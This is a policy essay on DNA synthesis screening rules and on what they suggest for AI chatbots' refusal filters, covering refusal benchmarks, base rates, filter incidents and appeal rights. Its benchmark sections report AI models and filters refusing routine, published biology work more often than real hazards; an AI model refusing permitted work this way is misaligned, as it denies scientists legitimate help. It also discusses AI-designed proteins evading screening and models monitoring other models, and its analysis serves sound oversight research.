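In October 2010 the US health department, HHS, issued voluntary guidance advising DNA synthesis companies to verify customers and screen orders for pathogens and toxins that the law already controlled. This limited list spared companies from judging which other genes were dangerous. Officials rejected a request for a broader list because nobody could yet reliably identify dangerous genes from their sequence. They also declined to give customers a way to appeal refusals, since companies could already turn down orders for many reasons.

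In 2023 HHS widened the guidance to cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from unregulated organisms. It also added benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Epstein and colleagues report that many commenters on the draft wanted a central database of these sequences, but some warned that publishing it would itself be hazardous. HHS conceded in the final guidance that a full database might not exist.

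The next year OSTP, the White House science office, issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which scientists with federal funding would have to buy from companies that declared they followed it. The April draft covered every sequence found only in a regulated pathogen. The September version covered only those that help make the pathogen harmful, so a company could ignore its housekeeping genes. Screening would therefore depend less on a list of organisms and more on a judgment about what each gene does, which should reduce false alarms if people can make that judgment accurately.

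The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took a year and a half. Meanwhile, researchers disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied or the framework had cancelled it.

#### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The main change is that companies can no longer simply vouch for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will set standards and test the screening systems, and HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must send orders above a minimum length through a verified screener, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified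 screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties for scientists who break the rules are like those in the July policy on high-risk research. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the shift from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall, who also criticised the July ban on gain-of-function funding, said screening was only one tool and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

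The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't bind laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly three-quarters of American customers are federally funded. The policy's share of customers doesn't measure how much risk it removes, because someone planning an attack can avoid applying for a grant.

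Closing the gap would take a law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA in the United States, and the House has its own bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a law, since those that already screen compete with those that don't. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that such rules can also favour large companies, which can afford to comply.

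#### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. Under this guidance, customers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern, and companies should ask them to update their details every 18 months.

The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would go further than anything in force in the United States. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, regardless of who funds the research. National authorities would audit companies and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They also estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases, so strict rules in either market could change what foreign suppliers do. *Compounding Asymmetries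 in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many companies in poorer countries still have no official instructions to screen.

### A weakness repaired before publication

Research on what screening software misses is itself dual-use, because it can help both the software's makers and an attacker. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI could help design harmful proteins that some screening tools would miss. They also helped produce a fix that left only about 3% of their test cases undetected. The team included people from Microsoft, DNA manufacturers, IBBIS and companies that make screening tools, so those who could fix the problem knew about it before the public did.

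The paper appeared in *Science* with its general finding public and its sensitive details under controlled access. IBBIS holds the restricted data and methods, grouped by hazard level, and reviews requests from researchers who explain who they are and why they need the material. The NSABB had wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 papers, and Keim had wanted one for Arnon's botulinum sequence.

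This case was easier than either of those because only a handful of tools needed repair, and developers can update software in a few months, whereas a vaccine or an antitoxin may take years. But the repair doesn't help where a company hasn't installed it or doesn't screen orders. It would be useful to know how many requests IBBIS has granted and refused, and how long each took, because a slow or overcautious gatekeeper can suppress research almost as effectively as a ban.

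In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) confirmed in a later test that the repaired tools worked, but argued that AI made new approaches to screening urgent. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) propose one such approach, predicting what a sequence would do as well as checking what it resembles. That would catch hazards that no list names, but each decision would then depend on a prediction, and a customer could find a mistaken prediction harder to dispute than a mistaken match.

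### What would carry over to refusing questions?

Screening software can flag an order for human review without the company refusing it. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has a single harm threshold, although they would let it pass doubtful cases to people. DNA companies in effect use two thresholds, a low one for review and a higher one for refusal. Suppose a misuse would cost $10 million, an honest order is worth $1,000 to the customer, and a review costs $14 and always gives the right answer. Reviewing an order is then worthwhile whenever the chance of misuse is above about 1.4 in a million ($14 divided by $10 million). Without a review, refusing the order would be better than shipping it only if that chance were above 1 in 10,000.

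Human review can reduce wrongful refusals even when reviewers make mistakes. If software flags 85 harmless orders and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of them, about four are refused, compared with all 85 if the software automatically refused every order it flagged.

This division of work depends on having enough reviewers. An AI service that received 100 million questions a day and flagged the same share as SecureDNA, 0.85%, would need about 28,000 people working eight-hour days to review the flags at 16 minutes each. If AI did most of the preparation and each flag took a person one minute, the service would still need about 1,800. Gene buyers also expect to wait for their orders, so a review can take a day without losing the sale. Most chatbot users expect an answer in seconds, so human review is realistic only for a small share of questions, such as those where wrongly answering and wrongly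 refusing could both do serious harm.

Checking the customer is more promising at that scale than checking each request. If verifying a toxicologist costs $14 and she asks 1,000 questions over the next 18 months, the check costs 1.4 cents per question. Verification also gives the system some evidence about the benefit of answering, which a fixed harm threshold leaves out. A virologist at a known laboratory could then get answers that an anonymous user could not.

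But most buyers of synthetic DNA are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, which have websites, publications and safety officers. Many people with good reasons to ask about a poison, such as a parent whose child has swallowed something or a novelist checking a plot, have none of these. HHS suggested in 2010 that companies ask customers without an institution for references, which is reasonable for a gene but absurd for a question about cleaning products. Some people would also rather not ask at all than give up their anonymity. A sensible system would answer most questions for anyone and ask for identification only where the possible harm was severe.

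Refusing a DNA order also withholds less than refusing to answer a question. A scientist who can't buy a gene can usually still read its sequence in a public database, discuss it with colleagues and order it from another company. Refusing to answer withholds the knowledge itself, at least from someone who can't find it elsewhere. An answer is also easier to pass on. A tube of DNA goes to one address, and the recipient needs a laboratory to use it or make more, but a verified user can forward an answer to a thousand strangers in a moment. Checking who asked is therefore a much weaker guide to who will end up with the answer.

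Finally, anyone with the same program can calculate how closely two DNA sequences resemble each other, even if experts disagree about what the resemblance means. Questions are harder to screen by their wording, because a nurse and a poisoner can use the same words, and two people can ask for the same thing with hardly a word in common. NIST can build its test from 400 sequences that experts have already labelled, but someone building a similar test for questions would first have to get experts to agree on which answers are dangerous.

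## What changes when software makes the judgment?

Between 2005 and mid-2016 the NSABB reviewed six manuscripts. An AI service that receives a million questions a day gets about twelve every second. If very few of those questions are dangerous, a filter can judge 99% of them correctly and still be wrong about nearly everyone it refuses.

### A thousand harmless refusals for one hazard

Suppose one question in 100,000 is hazardous, and a filter refuses 99% of hazardous questions and 1% of harmless ones. If it receives a million questions in a day, ten are hazardous, and it refuses nearly all of them. It also refuses about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in 1,000 is correct. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

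| Assumptions | Hazardous questions refused per day | Harmless questions refused per day | Harmless refusals for each hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| The filter catches 99.9% of hazards | 9.99 | 10,000 | 1,001 |
| It refuses only 0.1% of harmless questions | 9.9 | 1,000 | 101 |
| One question in 1,000 is hazardous | 990 | 9,990 | 10 |
| One in 10 million is hazardous | 0.099 | 10,000 | 101,000 |

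The ratio depends mostly on how rare hazards are, which nobody knows, and on how often the filter refuses harmless questions, which designers can partly control. Catching more hazards hardly changes it. But reducing false refusals usually means missing more hazards. If cutting false refusals to 0.1% also lowered the catch rate to 90%, the filter would refuse 9,000 fewer harmless questions a day but answer one hazardous question every day instead of one every ten days.

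A filter that wrongly refuses a thousand questions for each hazardous one it stops may still be worth using. If each false refusal wastes $5 of somebody's time, the filter in the first row costs $50,000 a day, or about $5,000 for each hazardous question it stops. That is worth paying if answering the hazardous question would have had more than a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. For a $1 million fraud, the chance would have to be above 1 in 200.

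People could check the refusals. In one experiment, checking a DNA customer took 16 minutes and cost $14. At that rate, checking a day's refusals would take about 330 reviewers and cost about $140,000, or $14,000 for each hazard. A reviewer who checked 30 refusals a day would see a real hazard about once every seven weeks, and so would get little practice at recognising one. If reviewers still judged 95% of cases correctly, about 500 harmless questions a day would stay refused instead of 10,000, but reviewers would also wrongly release a hazardous answer every two days.

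Software can also take the second look. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training for cases in which a model had reached the internet and caused a security incident. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. People spending 16 minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 1,200 working years. But a model checking other models' work may miss the same things they do.

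### What tests of refusals found

The 1% in the example is invented. In 2026 several groups measured how often AI models refuse biology questions. They chose difficult questions, so their rates are much higher than the rate for everything people ask.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks, and each combination tried every task three times. Sixty-one tasks were routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 were invented requests that sounded ordinary but concealed a hazard an expert could find by analysing the data.

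The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Because the routine tasks came from published papers, a system that refuses them is stricter than the journals were. Most refusals came from a filter that the provider runs separately from the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

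Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to alarming words rather than to the biology. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between each combination's refusal rates on tasks with alarming words and on tasks with real hazards. That is weak evidence, because a strict system will refuse more of both kinds however well it judges them. Stronger evidence is that the tasks with alarming words were refused more often than the hazardous ones. But the specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, so the test shows that wording can mislead the filters, not how often it does in normal use.

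*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of protein-design tasks. Each set repeats the same task with three different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a more worrying microbe, and one that is a toxin or comes from a regulated microbe. Given the same prompts, 19 models had refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's provider predicted its refusals, but its country of origin did not. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code, which suggests a standard block rather than reasoning about each case.

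A model can refuse often and still judge poorly. One that refuses 95% of risky prompts and 90% of benign ones barely distinguishes between them. Its Youden's J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.05, compared with 0.55 for a model that refuses 60% of risky prompts and 5% of benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions, without refusing more of the risky prompts.

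Weidener and colleagues labelled prompts by organism, using official lists and database tags, so their J mainly measures how closely refusals follow a hazard list. One of their riskiest prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and a model that helps with it gets a lower score even though the protein could be the start of a treatment.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, relied on expert judgment instead. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts and agreed that models should refuse 398 and answer 144 when the user is a member of the general public. Across 52 models, the share of the 398 refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its wrongful refusals clustered around topics close to dangerous ones.

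This is a more reassuring picture of false refusals than BioSecBench gives. The questions may explain part of the difference. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, while BioSecBench's routine tasks are real laboratory analyses full of technical terms. Working scientists' requests are probably closer to BioSecBench's tasks. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's request for a report on how a method removes human material from patient samples before sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model he and a colleague tried answered. One request is weak evidence about refusal rates, but a filter's designers can easily overlook this kind of work.

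Some overcaution is deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and cut blocks by about 85%. Blocked questions go to a weaker model, so the asker loses less than under a flat refusal.

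### Screening preprints

Biologists often post papers on the server bioRxiv before a journal has reviewed them. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted there in 2024 and 2025 for dangerous agents and related terms, and kept the 2,361 that matched. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent on 17 criteria, such as whether the research made a microbe more harmful. It scored each paper three times, from 0 for no evidence to 5 for explicit evidence, and the researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

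The language model therefore judged only 1,000 of the 52,713 papers. If the remaining keyword matches are similar, it would flag about 550 in all, or 1% of the total. A small board could read that many, since it comes to roughly five a week. Base rates are a much smaller problem for preprints than for chatbots because there are so few preprints.

The accuracy of the flags is harder to judge. Sharma and colleagues scored 500 bioRxiv papers without the keywords the same way, along with 500 papers from a server that mostly covers other sciences. The two groups averaged 0.02 and 0.001, respectively, compared with 1.16 for the keyword matches. So the model can distinguish papers about dangerous agents from other papers, but the keyword search had already done that. The check doesn't show that the model can distinguish a worrying influenza paper from a routine one.

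The researchers also measured agreement among the three runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 17 criteria scored from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the level usually expected for firm conclusions. Eight reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative ones. Agreement was lowest on whether a paper revealed how to make or obtain an agent, which is one of the things a reviewer would most want to know. Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives several criteria different names in different tables.

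Even perfect agreement would show only that the model is consistent, and declassification software can consistently apply the same misreading of the rules. Using 17 criteria also creates many chances to flag a paper by mistake. If each criterion wrongly flagged 1.5% of papers, independently of the others, together they would flag about 23%, as many as the study found. The flags may still be right, but the total isn't evidence that they are. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human validation. A much better test would be to have experts judge 100 flagged and 100 unflagged papers without telling them which were which.

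### Boards and filters compared

The NSABB spent five and a half weeks on its first review of the H5N1 papers. A filter takes seconds, which matters to a doctor or student waiting for an answer. But some board members changed their minds during those weeks after hearing the data and expert analysis, and a filter that blocks a question before the model can analyse it prevents such reconsideration. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the hazardous tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused 14.5% to 19.6% of them, up from 13%. Filters had blocked so many requests that few cases were left for this comparison.

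Software can also apply one standard to everyone, which should remove much of the variation between reviewers, but in practice that standard changes over time. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous ones. That was an improvement, but a biologist whose harmless prompt went unanswered on 29 October would not have known to try again.

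Boards usually know more about who is asking than a filter, which may receive only the question. Anthropic does have a verification programme that gives life-science professionals looser safeguards, but a person's profession doesn't reveal their intentions. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its published examples were working scientists, some of whom had hidden the purpose of their research, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm.

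Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Normally a funding agency would judge such a proposal after reading the whole plan and asking about the laboratory. The scientist could still have applied without Claude's help, so the agency may still have had to judge the proposal.

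The NSABB also received a classified briefing before its second vote. A public chatbot's filter normally has no classified intelligence, and adding it would be risky because a refusal based only on a secret would show that there was something to hide, just as the missing physics papers did for Flyorov in 1942.

Boards can negotiate, as Ellen Knight did when she spent 14 hours with John Bolton working out changes to his book. Software could compromise in far less time by leaving out one step of an answer or offering a general explanation. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts. Such responses protect people only if they omit the dangerous part, rather than attach a warning to a complete answer.

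Software's clearest advantage is that it can follow many small questions over time. Suppose someone asks 50 questions, and each answer adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a serious harm. A filter that checks each question separately against a 1% threshold allows all of them, although together they add about 10 points. A provider that reviews the whole account can notice the pattern, as Anthropic did with its 35 research efforts. A journal editor sees only one manuscript. But the provider has to keep and search people's conversations, and it can't see what the same person asked a competitor's model.

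### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Suppose ten reviewers each miss 10% of hazards, independently. The chance that all ten miss a particular hazard is one in 10 billion. If the ten reviewers are copies of one model, the chance is 10%, because they all miss the same hazards. Reviewers make the same number of mistakes on average in both cases, but with the copies, anyone can get a missed hazard past every reviewer until someone fixes the model. A wrong entry in a classification guide creates the same problem.

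Different models can also have the same gaps in what they refuse. Marshall and colleagues found one topic on which most of the 52 models answered every hazardous prompt. That topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models let through. Having a second company's model check the first would not have helped much on that topic.

A mistake in how a company sets up its filter can matter more than the filter's judgment. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking of biological weapons questions and the record of what the filter would have flagged. Between May 2025 and April 2026, it affected about 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 contractors who were giving feedback on models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors,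 but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even relatively unskilled attackers.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had another model search all of them, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from safety testing. This suggests that little misuse occurred, provided the searching model recognised it. The NSABB could never have gone back over 11 months of everyone's decisions like this. A software fix also takes effect as widely and quickly as the original mistake, whereas correcting an error in human reviewers' training means retraining each of them.

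### The most permissive developer decides

After Joliot's group published in April 1939, other physicists' silence no longer protected much. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a scientist reveals a dangerous finding at a conference although most of the team thinks it should stay secret. This can happen without anyone being malicious or unusually careless. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the outcome, and that person is more likely than the others to be mistaken.

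The chance that someone releases a harmful answer grows with the number of developers deciding independently. Suppose releasing an answer would do one unit of net harm, and each developer's estimate of its value has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that release would do good. If five developers decide independently, the chance that at least one releases the answer is about 58%. With ten, it is 82%. If the five followed a majority vote, the chance of release would be about 3%.

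Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore argue that people in this position should sometimes defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote, even when they are confident. Boards routinely do this. Prepublication review can produce the opposite error, because the most pessimistic agency may make the decision.

AI developers resemble the scientists who act alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in BioTIER, and using all 52 models raised the total only to 388. The unilateralist's curse only partly describes this situation, because it assumes that everyone wants the same result and differs only in their estimates. Some developers may care less about biosecurity or more about openness, and the shared gap shows that their errors aren't independent. But someone looking for an answer can still get it from a permissive model, whatever its developer's reasons.

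A strict developer might conclude that refusing is pointless if a rival will answer anyway, because refusal then turns away honest users and adds little safety. A rule that counts only the harm added by release would also tend to allow the answer. The argument is strong when weaker models can answer the question well. When bede.im's colleague graded the reports on sample preparation, two models with freely downloadable weights scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%.

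The argument is weaker for the hardest questions. BioTIER counted whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful, and Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. If that gap holds for dangerous biology, one company's refusal delays access by about four months. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use the time, as it did with the secret weaknesses in cryptography.

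### Can anyone calibrate the chance of a catastrophe?

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but nobody can check it for a filter that estimates the chance of a serious biological attack, because such attacks almost never happen.

Even for common events, a clean record can prove little. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that a system for screening AI agents' genome-writing plans refused none of 288 legitimate ones. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only wrongful refusal rates above 1.03%, so the true rate could still be 1%, which in the earlier example meant 10,000 wrongful refusals a day. The bound also assumes that the plans were independent, but researchers had produced them from a fixed set of templates.

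The filter removes most of the evidence about catastrophes, because nobody learns what would have happened if it had answered the questions it refused. The filter in the first example answers a hazardous question only once every ten days, or about 36 times a year. A year without a disaster therefore rules out only a risk above about 8% per hazardous answer.

Counting every answer instead of only the hazardous ones doesn't help much. Suppose one system estimates the average chance of disaster at one in a million per answer and another estimates it at one in 10 million. The chance of getting through a million answers without a disaster is 37% if the first estimate is right and 90% if the second is. A million answers with no known disaster would therefore favour the second estimate by only about 2.5 to 1, and only if people would have noticed a disaster and traced it to an answer.

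Developers can instead estimate the probability of each step that leads to harm. Suppose one in 10,000 people asking a question wants to hurt people, the answer gives one in 100 of them something they couldn't get elsewhere, and one in 1,000 of those then succeeds. The chance that answering a request leads to a successful attack is then one in a billion. Researchers can study some of these steps without waiting for an attack. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall help with laboratory work related to virology. Many people in both groups failed to finish, which made an effect harder to detect. The result also dates quickly, since Anthropic thinks its 2026 model could help a malicious user significantly.

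Errors in the steps also multiply. If each of the three numbers could be five times too high or too low, the true chance could be from one in 125 billion to one in 8 million.

A filter could also predict something that happens more often, such as whether a panel of experts would call an answer dangerous, and its developer could test those predictions every week. But a filter that predicts the experts' judgments perfectly will share their mistakes, and experts can disagree as sharply as the NSABB's members did over Fouchier's paper.

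### Are rough numbers better than none?

Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive*'s article without estimating how likely the harm was. If he had written down a probability, the magazine's physicists could have asked where it came from, and a reader could have compared it with the odds in other cases. An explicit estimate gives critics much more to examine than an official's feeling that a paper is too dangerous. It also lets two people who disagree find the step they disagree on. One may think that few askers are malicious, while the other thinks that a malicious asker would learn a lot.

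A poor estimate is sometimes good enough. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and an answer is worth $10,000 to the asker. Releasing the answer is worthwhile if the chance that it leads to disaster is below one in a million. The whole range in the last example, up to one in 8 million, is below that, so the decision is the same anywhere in the range, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100.

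For an answer worth $100, however, the limit is one in 100 million, which is inside the range. A system that reported a chance of one in a billion would release the answer, while one that used the cautious end of the range, as Bengio and colleagues' 2024 rule is meant to do, would refuse it. Both decisions would look like calculations, but the result would depend on how the system treats uncertainty, which can't be determined from the data. This is the strongest form of the complaint about false precision. People may also trust a number more than the guesses behind it deserve, or adjust the guesses until they get the verdict they want.

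A developer can use such numbers to rank questions without believing they are true probabilities. Anthropic describes its biology filter as a movable boundary, with a safety margin of questions that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. To place such a boundary, the company needs the filter to rank riskier questions above safer ones, and experts can check that ranking without waiting for a disaster. They can't check in the same way whether the boundary is in the right place, because that depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If the developer reported a range with each estimate, reviewers could at least see which refusals depend on how it treats uncertainty, and look at those first when time is limited.

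## Who can contest an automated refusal, and who answers for it?

A US citizen who thinks the government is keeping a document secret unnecessarily can require it to review that decision, and can then appeal to a panel that overrules agencies in most of the cases it decides. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user can usually do little more than rephrase it or try another model.

### Appealing against a government secret

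A requester first asks an agency to re-examine a particular document through mandatory declassification review. The agency has a year to decide. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which then has 180 days. After a second refusal, or once the agency misses either deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), as ISOO (2026) explains in its August notice on appeals.

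President Clinton created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) in 1995. Its members come from the National Security Council, the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA joins them when a case involves its own secrets. The panel decides by majority vote, so a single agency can't block a release the way it can block a passage in prepublication review. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credits this rule with ending needless secrecy for particular records, especially at the CIA and the Defense Department. An agency head who loses has 60 days to appeal to the President, who alone can reverse the panel's decision.

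The first three rows below come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), and the last from ISOO.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
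| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The panel became more willing to release documents over time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, the panel released at least part of 64% of the first 1,195 documents. Subtracting those from the total for 1996–2019 gives about 81% for the next 1,973. The federation concluded that someone outside the agency that created a secret should also have the power to release it.

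Because requesters choose which documents to appeal, these figures don't show that agencies are wrong about three-quarters of their secrets. Suppose an agency withholds 1,000 documents, 100 of them needlessly. If an experienced historian appeals 40, including 30 of the needless ones, the panel will overrule the agency in 75% of the appeals, although the agency was wrong about only 10% of the documents it withheld. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that three people had filed 820 of the 1,195 appeals then waiting. Results also seem to depend on who appeals. According to the National Archives, between 2015 and 2019 the panel released at least part of 96% of the documents Michael Ravnitzky had appealed for, but only 69% of William Burr's.

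A document also counts as released in part even if the agency discloses only one paragraph. Appeals often take more than ten years, so some documents may have needed to be secret when the agency refused to release them but become harmless before the panel voted.

The backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, and is still above 1,200. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. At that pace it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. LLRX notes that the process therefore suits historians, who can wait, and largely excludes journalists. LLRX also complains that agencies didn't treat the panel's rulings as precedents and that the panel published no real explanation of them, so requesters had to win the same argument repeatedly.

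New rules in August 2026 address some of this. Agencies must now update their classification guides to match the panel's rulings. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that more than half the waiting appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline. The panel can now send these appeals back, giving the agency another year for a first decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal. That could shrink the backlog quickly if agencies comply. But the notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline, so someone who has already waited ten years may wait another year and still not get a decision.

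### Why a chatbot's refusal is harder to contest

A historian seeking a withheld document knows that it exists, and often knows its date and author, but a chatbot user doesn't know what the refused answer would have been. If a filter blocked the question before the model responded, no answer exists, and anyone hearing an appeal would have to get the model to write one privately.

Users may not know that a safeguard has affected their answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with some safeguards that users couldn't see, because it could target hidden ones more narrowly and finish them sooner. It soon apologised and called the choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). By the end of the month it had promised to notify users when it blocked a request to Fable 5.

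Explaining a refusal is difficult too. If a service tells a chemist that it refused because the third step of his plan would work, it has answered his question. A vague reason such as "chemical safety" reveals little, but it also makes the refusal hard to contest. The government avoids this problem by letting panel members with clearances read the whole document, but chatbot users have no comparable outside panel.

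Some refusals of harmless questions are also deliberate, because Anthropic builds a safety margin into its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that, with such a margin, someone who finds a minor way around a filter may reach only harmless material. A user who proves that her question was harmless therefore hasn't shown that the filter malfunctioned. She would have to show that the margin is too wide, which she can't do with one question.

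### What the law offers

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron examined government software that makes decisions about people. In Colorado's benefits system, for example, programmers had built in more than 900 incorrect rules. Citron proposed that such systems record the rules behind each decision, that officials hearing appeals explain how far they relied on the software, and that agencies test the software for errors. Her proposals would suit a chatbot that refuses questions, but the constitutional right to due process applies against the government, so a private developer can choose whether to adopt them.

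Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which binds private companies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions where a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

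Article 22 of the GDPR would rarely cover a single refused question, because the effect is usually small and the filter may be classifying the text rather than the person. It is more likely to cover losing an account or being denied verified access, if software alone decides and someone's work depends on that access. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. This suggests that a company might not avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But the article protects only individuals, so a security firm couldn't use it.

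The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to an appeals system. If a social network removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the company can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to reach a non-binding decision.

These rules cover online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. They might apply to a public gallery of user-made chatbots, but they don't cover an ordinary refusal, which happens in a private conversation and doesn't remove anything the user posted.

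### What AI companies offer instead

Companies mostly offer some users looser filters rather than a way to contest a refusal. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The second is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed reviews. The third covers tests of systems such as power grids and has no target time, because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. If officials effectively made that decision, a rejected applicant could at least argue that due process applied, though American courts usually require more than cooperation with the government before applying it to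 a private company.

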